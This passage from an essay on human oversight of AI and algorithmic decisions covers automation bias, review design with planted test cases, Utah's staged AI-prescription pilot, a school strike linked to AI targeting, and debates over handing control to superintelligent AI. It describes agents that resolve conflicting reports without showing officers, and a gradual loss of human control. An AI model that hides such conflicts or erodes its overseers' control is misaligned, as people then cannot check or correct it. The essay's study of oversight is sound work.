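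Green draws a less convincing conclusion from a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling. The court let judges consider a risk score in sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence, and upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it anyway. Green points out that a score that can't change any decision is useless. That is a good objection to the court's reasoning, but an agency can let a score change many decisions and still allow a judge to reject it.

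Defenders of human oversight have other replies. Much of the evidence comes from members of the public in online experiments, and Green accepts that nobody knows how far better design could improve oversight. Several of the roles that Crootof and colleagues list, such as giving reasons and protecting dignity, don't depend on catching errors. Removing the reviewer also wouldn't make an agency choose better software.

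Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm for serious decisions, it must justify the algorithm in writing, show by experiment that its staff can oversee it, and get approval from the public or an elected body. He would leave decisions that need little discretion mostly or wholly to the algorithm if it is trustworthy, and decisions that need a lot of discretion wholly to people if it is not. In between, people would decide, and they would use the algorithm only if tests showed that it improved their decisions. Under this scheme, no one would have to approve each flood forecast from a well-tested model, but an official would normally still choose where to send the last two buses.

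Walter (2023) recommends in a policy brief that agencies use human monitors only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand. This standard is hard to meet for a new system, because nobody has had time to collect the proof. Until then, leaving the monitor out isn't obviously safer.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias can make an official act on a wrong recommendation, or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites studies in which complex tasks and time pressure made the bias worse. Green reports that London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Practice doesn't necessarily help. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, people did not learn to disregard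 poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

People can also trust a machine too little, a problem researchers call algorithm aversion. Both problems matter in an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

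The researchers had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much borrowed money to return. Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking looked at pairs of these people and chose which one to hire for the adding task or lend money to. Some professionals decided alone. Others saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told them which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

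The professionals followed the two systems about equally. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. The fair AI removed that preference, and the generic AI turned it into a preference for men. So the warning and the freedom to choose did not stop the discrimination.

But they often didn't follow the AI. Even when it graded one candidate two points higher than the other, they chose that candidate only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI, and on average they earned no more with an AI than without one. They adopted some of the generic AI's bias and lost much of the benefit of its predictions.

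The experiment paid participants for picking candidates who performed well, not for being fair. It therefore shows that professionals won't reliably correct discrimination at their own expense, but not that they can't recognise it. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the machine. An employer who wants reviewers to correct bias should explicitly make that part of their job.

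### Screeners who resisted wrong scores

De-Arteaga and colleagues found more encouraging results among officials handling real cases. In Allegheny County, call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 they began seeing a risk score from 1 to 20. The software marked the highest-risk cases for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop one.

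A fault made the software miscalculate some of the inputs to the scores, for instance by recording a family's history as zero. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared them with what the workers did.

Workers investigated 66% of the cases marked as mandatory, compared with 57% of those that the software had marked by mistake. They did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The workers seem to have chosen well, because the agency opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families they investigated, compared with 15% of the others they investigated.

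This is good evidence against the claim that people can't resist a wrong score. It doesn't show that the workers recognised which scores were wrong, because someone who gave every score limited weight and relied mainly on the call and the file would produce the same pattern. If the scores are good, that habit leads to some worse decisions. The workers also declined to investigate 29% of the cases that a correct score would have marked as mandatory, though some of those decisions may have been sensible, since the score left out what the caller had said.

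De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest three reasons for the workers' success. The workers could still open the original records, where the missing history was visible. They had learned to judge cases before the tool existed. The score also came without an explanation, and an explanation might have discouraged them from looking further. The study couldn't test these reasons separately, but any agency can easily provide access to the original records.

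### Keeping the skill to check

The experience workers gained before the tool was introduced is harder to preserve. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired later would resist wrong scores as well as earlier hires did, but they can't tell from their data. A clerk who has never assessed an application without a score may not recognise a suspicious score.

Experienced people may lose skill too. Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI to help spot growths. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28% to 22%. This was not a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

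Such a loss matters if the county relies on an official to check its flood forecasts or to make them when the software fails. The county may not need that skill if a second forecasting system can take over instead. Where people do need the skill, new staff should learn the work without the software, and everyone should regularly decide some cases without it. The county can compare those decisions from year to year. If the clerk's catch rate fell from 30% to 20% while she still reversed 3% of correct refusals, she would help only where the software was wrong more than 13% of the time.

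### Sending people the right cases

At her current ratio of 10 to 1, the clerk helps wherever the software is wrong in more than one case in 11, or about 9%. The county should therefore look for groups of cases with a higher error rate. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 refusals involve missing documents or a score close to the threshold, and 30 of the 50 errors are among them. The error rate in that group is 15%.

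| Refusals the clerk reviews | Wrong ones caught | Correct ones reversed | Errors left among all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| All 1,000 | 15 | 28 | 63 |
| The doubtful 200 | 9 | 5 | 46 |
| The doubtful 200, if extra time doubles her catch rate | 18 | 5 | 37 |

Two minutes on each of the 1,000 would take her about 33 hours. In the same time, she could spend ten minutes on each of the 200. The Swedish mammography trial similarly used AI to decide which images needed a second radiologist.

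This works only if the warning signs appear in the cases that contain errors. In Allegheny, a family whose history the software had wrongly recorded as zero might have looked like a clear case of low risk. The county should therefore also examine a random sample of the other 800, mainly to estimate how many errors it is missing.

Applicants can help catch the software's errors. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, complains that research on oversight usually focuses on the official rather than the person subject to the decision. Yet a family may see at once that the software has the wrong address or has counted a cousin's claim as theirs. If the county sends applicants the main facts in their case before refusing them, it can send any case with a disputed fact to review.

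### Setting up the review

Like the manager with her forecasts, the clerk should record her own answer before she sees the software's. Green cites experiments in which this improved decisions. But the clerk may then defend her first answer, as the people who did worst in Ming's forecasting pilot may have done. If she and the software disagree, a second person could decide, as in the hybrid confirmation tree. This process takes at least as long as deciding without software, which is another reason to review fewer cases.

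To measure her catch rate, the county can mix made-up cases in with the real ones, each with a recommendation it knows to be right or wrong. With 40 planted errors, a measured catch rate of 30% would be accurate to within about 14 percentage points. Measuring a 3% reversal rate to within 2 points takes about 300 correct recommendations, so the county may have to pool several clerks' results. If planted errors are much more common than real ones, clerks may become unusually alert, and the test would then overstate how well they normally do.

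The county can also use the same cases to find out how much time a review needs. It could give clerks two, five or ten minutes per case and see when the catch rate stops rising. It could then base the daily caseload on that time, rather than dividing the number of files by the number of clerks.

Clerks should record their reasons and evidence whenever they reverse a recommendation. If only reversals require paperwork, agreeing is easier, so the county should also ask for reasons in a random sample of agreements. A separate team can then investigate some of the reversals and agreements in depth. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases.

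Someone also needs the power to stop the system. Allegheny's workers did not follow many of the wrong scores, but nobody found the fault until some time after the tool was introduced. If the county logs each time a worker reverses a score, staff can check the software when reversals rise unusually in one week. The official who can stop the system should have a replacement ready, such as last year's paper procedure, because few people will stop a system if that means nobody gets paid.

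### Utah's acne prescriptions

An agency can change how much of an AI's work people review over time. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Utah is letting an AI from Nolla Health write initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. The one-year pilot began on 5 October and covers adults with mild to moderate acne. The AI can choose from only eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

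For the first 100 patients, physicians review every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. For the next 400, the AI sends prescriptions directly and physicians review them all afterwards. After that, they check a sample of at least 10%. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that to move to the next stage, as well as treating enough patients, the AI must match the physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time and must not miss any "hard stop", meaning a patient who should not get the drug.

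This is a sensible way to start when nobody yet knows how good the AI or its reviewers are. The 95% test is fairly strict, since an AI whose true rate of agreement with physicians was 90% would have only about a 6% chance of passing it on 100 prescriptions. But if the physicians see the AI's choice first, automation bias could raise the agreement rate.

The hard-stop test is weaker than it sounds because the first 100 patients may include few who should be refused the drug. If there are only five, an AI that catches all of them could still plausibly miss up to 45% of such patients later. In *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Regulators should ask how many of those cases involved patients the AI should have refused.

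Sampling 10% at the end is also weak at catching rare errors. If five of 500 prescriptions were seriously wrong, the sample would have about a 41% chance of including at least one. The pilot therefore also depends on patients, who can message a physician at any time, and on the company, which must report adverse events within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. A physician chosen by the state's medical licensing board will oversee the reviews.

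John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, told the *Los Angeles Times* that he doubts AI tools can meet the standards needed to practise medicine alone. A pilot of acne creams can't settle whether they can, because the likely side effects, such as redness and peeling, are mild.

Staged review is useful only if the state is willing to stay at an early stage. In Utah's older pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. About three months in, a practitioner still had to authorise every renewal, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic also rates each disagreement between its AI and the clinicians by medical risk, which is more informative than an agreement rate alone. A county that copies this approach should decide in advance what would make it tighten review again, such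 as a serious error or a major software update.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American strikes hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The article cites a Bloomberg report that Pentagon investigators had found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike.

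The US military was using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). The public therefore has no official account of who approved the target, how long they had, what they saw, or what the AI contributed.

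Newsweek reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. That pace is a reason to ask how the approvals worked, but it doesn't prove that people approved targets without checking them. A single officer approving all of them could hardly have checked anything, but twenty teams working in parallel would have had nearly half an hour for each target, and planners may have examined many of the targets long before the war.

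Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. Even if a human did approve this target, that person may have had no way to notice the mistake. If the imagery was out of date, an officer looking at it would probably have made the same error as the software, even with an hour to study it.

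A useful check would have needed separate information, such as a recent photograph, and someone with the authority to hold the strike until it arrived. Commanders could also limit the number of strikes to the number of such checks their teams can complete. That would slow a campaign, which has military disadvantages, so setting the limit is partly a decision about how many civilian deaths to risk for speed. As with the evacuation threshold, people with the standing to decide this should do so beforehand.

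AI agents could make approval even harder. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), the philosopher Jovana Davidovic argues that agents built on language models take over initiative and interpretation, because they choose which sensors to consult and how to reconcile conflicting reports before an officer sees the result. Suppose a drone video shows people entering a building that an older report lists as a military store. An agent might resolve the conflict itself and present the building as a valid target, and the officer would not know that the sources had disagreed.

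Davidovic concludes that militaries can't justifiably use some of these agents in lethal operations under current and foreseeable conditions. Her argument is conceptual, and she says it is unclear how far militaries have adopted the agents. Developers could help by requiring an agent to show the date of every image and any conflicting reports. But an officer still couldn't tell what the agent had left out unless she could open the original sources, as Allegheny's call workers could, and had time to read them.

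## Which reasons would remain if the models were better

Many of the reasons for keeping people involved depend on faults in the models that developers may fix. Suppose that in a few years the county can buy a model that forecasts better than anyone it could hire and has all the local facts, including the state of every floodgate. Suppose its moral judgements are also sound, though nobody can yet show this of any model. If it were wrong in one case in 1,000, a reviewer would have to be more than 999 times as likely to reverse a wrong recommendation as a right one to reduce errors.

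With such a model, the county would no longer need people to catch errors, supply private information or work out which site most deserves the buses. It would still need people to answer for the results, but it could make named people responsible for the model and the threshold without having anyone approve each case. Since the model already decides well, any further reason to involve people has to be about who decides.

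### Role reversal

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, the law professors Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) expect the argument that people catch machines' mistakes to "wear thin", so they look for one that would last. They argue that in a democracy, people who make decisions should be subject to the same kind of decision themselves. A juror who convicts a stranger knows that she could one day be on trial. A model can't go to prison, so it can never trade places with the defendant, and they conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

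In a follow-up, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez add that role reversal makes mercy easier and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. A model can recommend a shorter sentence, so they presumably mean that leniency counts as mercy only if it comes from someone who might have needed it. That distinction may matter a great deal to a society, but it probably matters less to a prisoner whose sentence would be two years shorter either way.

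Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role reversal is valuable for what it achieves, which AI judges might achieve by other means. For instance, if the aim is to stop powerful people from imposing rules they will never have to live under, the county could apply the same model and threshold to the councillors' own streets. This would probably not satisfy Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, who also care that the judge thinks "there but for the grace of God go I" in each case.

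Real judges don't reliably have that attitude. The bail judges, for example, grew stricter after an unrelated arrest. A judge with a salary and a house is also unlikely ever to be jailed for lack of bail money. The argument is strongest for juries, whose members come from the same public as the defendants, and for decisions to blame or punish someone. It gives no reason to prefer a human flood forecaster, because estimating a 4% chance of a flood doesn't involve judging anyone.

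### Legitimacy and consent

The philosopher David Estlund answers the claim that experts should rule because they know best by asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher applies this objection to rule by algorithm, which he calls algocracy. He argues that public decisions are legitimate partly because people can take part in them and understand them. An algorithm that nobody can understand threatens both, even if its results are excellent. Danaher doubts that either resisting such systems or finding ways to live with them would work without sacrificing other things we value.

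The county can answer part of this objection. Residents don't need to understand a weather model to see that 4% is below 5%, and they can vote out the councillors who chose the 5% threshold. They already accept decisions by engineers and doctors whose reasoning they can't follow.

The requirement of consent would be harder to meet if the model also proposed the evacuation threshold, and the council approved its proposal every year because the last ten had turned out well. Residents would still have a vote, but nobody they could vote for would be working out where to set the threshold. Residents must also be able to withdraw their consent. If the county has dismissed everyone who could run an evacuation without the model, a vote to stop using it means little.

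### The moral case for a human decision

Some people go further and claim that anyone subject to a serious decision has a moral right to have a human make it, regardless of the law. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, retells a case that makes the claim appealing. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she was refused federal housing help. No one found the mistake until one conscientious person looked into it.

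Huq, a law professor, examines four possible grounds for the right: accuracy, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the need for decisions to be reasoned and individual, and the wider effects on society. He finds that none supports a general right. Taylor's case is mainly about accuracy, so a better system would have helped her as much as a conscientious official did.

The demand for individual treatment is harder to dismiss. Suppose a court fined people because they belonged to a group in which 90% had broken a rule. The fine wouldn't deter anyone from breaking the rule, because obeying it wouldn't protect them. Huq replies that deterrence is the state's interest rather than the individual's, and that governments mostly use these tools for prediction, not blame. The first reply seems too quick, since someone who is fined whether or not she obeys surely has a complaint of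 her own. But her complaint is about the evidence, so it would also apply to a human judge who relied on the 90% figure, and a machine could meet it by examining what she had actually done.

Huq also considers whether requiring a person could usefully slow the state down. If an officer has to take part in every drone strike, there will probably be fewer strikes. That reason would still hold however much the drones improved, but it applies only to activities we want less of, and a legal limit on strikes might work better.

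Huq suggests replacing the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". He uses "well-calibrated" more broadly than forecasters do, to include avoiding flawed training data, meeting the industry's usual standards, and respecting due process, privacy and equality. He excluded ethical decisions from automation because he thought machines couldn't make them, now or in the foreseeable future. If a model could make them well, his argument would allow much more automation than he proposed in 2020.

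Others have reached similar conclusions. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* endorses a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) considers the purposes of that right, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that it has failed to serve any of them. He wants the law to find ways to foster human agency beyond keeping people in the loop.

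A human official isn't always better for people's dignity either. Huq mentions users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, who found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. He suggests that people claiming welfare, who often face stigma, might feel the same about a machine.

### What insisting on a person can cost

In 2018 Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at predicting which homes had defective water pipes. Huq reports that the city returned to human decisions under pressure from the community, and that it then found defective pipes at a much lower rate.

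Suppose 70% of the places such a tool picks have lead pipes, compared with 20% of the places officials pick. A city that can afford 1,000 excavations this year would replace 700 lead pipes if it used the tool and 200 if it didn't. Residents may have had good reasons to distrust the tool, but reassuring them by not using it would make 500 more households wait, most of whom would never know that their pipes could have been replaced sooner.

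The bail study allows a similar calculation with real figures. Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges, which means that 24 more people per 1,000 released missed court or were arrested again. Someone who thinks role reversal justifies human bail judges should be prepared to say whether it is worth those 24 additional cases, and whether it would still be worth it if there were 100.

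Sometimes the person affected can make that choice. A family applying for flood relief might prefer to have a clerk decide, even knowing that the clerk is more likely to be wrong. The county could respect that if the family would bear most of the harm from a mistake. That approach doesn't work for bail, where a worse decision can also harm a future victim, or for an evacuation, where a whole district has to follow the same forecast.

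### Setting purposes and standards

In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) place the human role in choosing goals rather than in judging individual cases. They use "anchor" to mean any point where outside information or a standard authorised by people enters an automated system.

They first show that you can't always tell from a system's own records whether it is still doing its job. Suppose the harbour gauge sticks at one metre. The model's log will look the same as if the water really were at one metre, so a monitor that reads only the log must give the same result in both cases and will be wrong in one of them. Adding monitors that read the same log doesn't help, because the missing information has to come from outside the system's records.

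They then ask how often to check a long task. Suppose each step is correct with probability at least p, as long as the earlier steps were correct. A run of L steps is then entirely correct with probability at least pᴸ. If the designer wants that probability to be at least τ, the longest run between checks is

L* = ln τ / ln p, rounded down.

| Reliability of each step (p) | Steps between checks for a 50% chance of no errors | Steps between checks for a 95% chance of no errors |
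|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13 | 1 |
| 99% | 68 | 5 |
| 99.9% | 692 | 51 |

As models improve, checks can therefore be much further apart, though Li and colleagues still want one before any serious irreversible action. They accept that machines can do much of the checking. Where software can verify every output, as with a mathematical proof, they think checks while the system is running could almost disappear. They would keep a final human signature only where the governing rules require someone to be accountable. But they say people must keep the authority to set and revise the goals, which in the county means the council keeps control of the threshold.

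The mathematics doesn't show that this authority has to be human, since a second gauge would expose the stuck one as well as a person looking at the water would. Li and colleagues assume a human authority by considering only systems that serve human purposes, under goals set by an authorised person or institution. This makes their conclusion close to true by definition. They also leave it to society to judge whether the goals are legitimate. Their scheme is useful to a county that has already decided to keep people in charge, but the reason for deciding that has to come from an argument like Estlund's or Danaher's.

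### Choosing and forecasting for ourselves

Some choices belong to the people who will live with them. Suppose the families in the mobile-home park are deciding whether to move inland for good, and a model predicts that 85% of them would be glad they had moved. Ji argues that a prediction like this can't settle such a decision, because moving may change what a person values, and she can't learn from a probability what it will mean to become that person. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit between opting, in which someone faces a life-changing choice as her own, and drifting, in which she ends up somewhere through inertia. Someone who drifts into a life that turns out well may still have lost something by not choosing it.

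Most people in the park would still want to know the 85% figure, and it would be odd to hide it. But the decision should stay with them even if the model could predict their satisfaction better than they could. An official who decided for the families would take the choice away from them just as letting the model decide would, so this reason doesn't support having an official approve the model's answer.

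Forecasting can also be worth doing for its own sake. Harford compares it to writing an essay. However good a language model's essay is, the person who typed the prompt has missed the thinking that goes into drafting and redrafting. He also cites a finding by Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes that forecasting tournaments reduce political polarisation, and he presumes this is because good forecasting requires an open mind. To make a forecast, someone who says that a tax will ruin the town has to decide whether that means a 30% or a 90% chance of more empty shops next year, and then sees whether more shops are empty.

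The county can get most of these benefits without acting on the human forecasts. Officers could forecast every storm, compare scores and argue about the results, while the manager uses the model's figure. People still play chess, although computers have beaten the best players for decades. The officers might put in less effort if they knew that nothing depended on their answers, and the finding about polarisation doesn't show how much of the benefit would remain if their forecasts weren't used. Even so, trying this would take a few hours of staff time, and the county would avoid the risk of deaths from acting on a worse forecast.

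### What the public objects to

Shany (2023) lists broad political support among the justifications given for new human rights, so public attitudes may affect whether a right to a human decision gains recognition.

In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported nine studies of decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. People objected to machines making these decisions, even when the outcome was good. The objection was linked to a belief that machines can't fully think or feel. Some changes, such as limiting the machine to giving advice, made people more accepting of its involvement, but the aversion was hard to eliminate.

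Later work on courts suggests that part of the objection might fade. Lat's *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)* mentions research showing that people see human judges as fairer than AI judges, a difference called the "human-AI fairness gap". Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia tested this gap in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022). It narrowed when the AI judge gave people a hearing and produced decisions that were easier to interpret. It also seemed to depend more on beliefs about the judge's accuracy and thoroughness than on whether people thought the judge understood them. If so, a better model with a good record should reduce it. According to The Regulatory Review, public preferences for human decisions may in time give way to demands for AI ones.

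Both sets of experiments used imagined cases and took place before most people had used a capable chatbot. Attitudes may have moved in either direction since then.

A preference for instructions from a person can matter even if it isn't well founded. Suppose 90% of a district's 1,000 residents would leave if the manager told them to, but only 80% would if the order came from software. Having the manager announce the model's decision would get another 100 people out. The county can test this by asking residents or running drills. If more residents would leave when she gives the order, she should announce it even if she contributed nothing to the forecast.

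### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI companies argued publicly about handing decisions to superintelligent AI, systems far more capable than any person. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to such systems. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. She describes the same reasoning as in the Flint example, that once an AI prevents disasters or cures diseases better than any person, refusing to hand over control means more people die.

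Mills also quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in February that when lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. She noted that he has also said there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei has often called for human control of AI, and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

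Leaders of rival companies had already spoken against a handover, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that offering people a cure for cancer in exchange for all their control over the future was "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

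In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that supporters of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better and faster decisions, but that even if they were right, nobody should give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. He thinks the same argument rules out government by AI.

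He distinguished governing from tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He expects automating these tasks to save many lives, but would consider limits where automation threatens jobs or where AI builds its own successors without meaningful human supervision. He added that people may prefer to do some things themselves, even if AI does them better. He also accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products.

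Castro (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Axios stood by its report. She suggests that the companies may disagree less in practice than in their rhetoric. Amodei, Altman and Wang all publicly reject handing society over to AI. Outsiders can't check what Anthropic's employees say in private.

Some critics were not persuaded. The Straits Times article says that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks, but he did defend one about autonomous weapons, and his distinction between governing and tasks could explain the one about life-critical cases. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that a legitimate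 democratic process would first ask whether to build such AI at all. That objection applies equally to his rivals, as does the blogger thezvi's complaint in *Being Against Handoverism* that most AI companies know a handover is unwanted but have no better plan.

Amodei's distinction is useful for a single decision. In the county, sending two buses where the council's rules direct them is a task, while deciding how many needless evacuations to accept for each life saved is governing. The distinction is less useful when many tasks add up. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gives his own view of how people could lose control without choosing to. He imagines a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and allocate the money. If the human managers only slow the company down, competition gives them a strong reason to step back,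 and the same could happen across the economy.

Ball said in a lecture that many people in the industry silently accept a future in which AI sidelines humans because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a similar view from an employee of a large AI company, who told her that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome but that he could see no other once superintelligence arrived.

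A county could reach a small version of this future by delegating the flood forecasts to AI one year, the buses the next, then the relief payments, and finally the report that advises the council on its threshold. Each step might be sensible, and the council would still vote at the end, but by then the councillors might not know enough to vote against the report's advice. Each year, before approving any new delegation, they could list everything the county has already handed over and run a drill to see which parts its staff could still take back.
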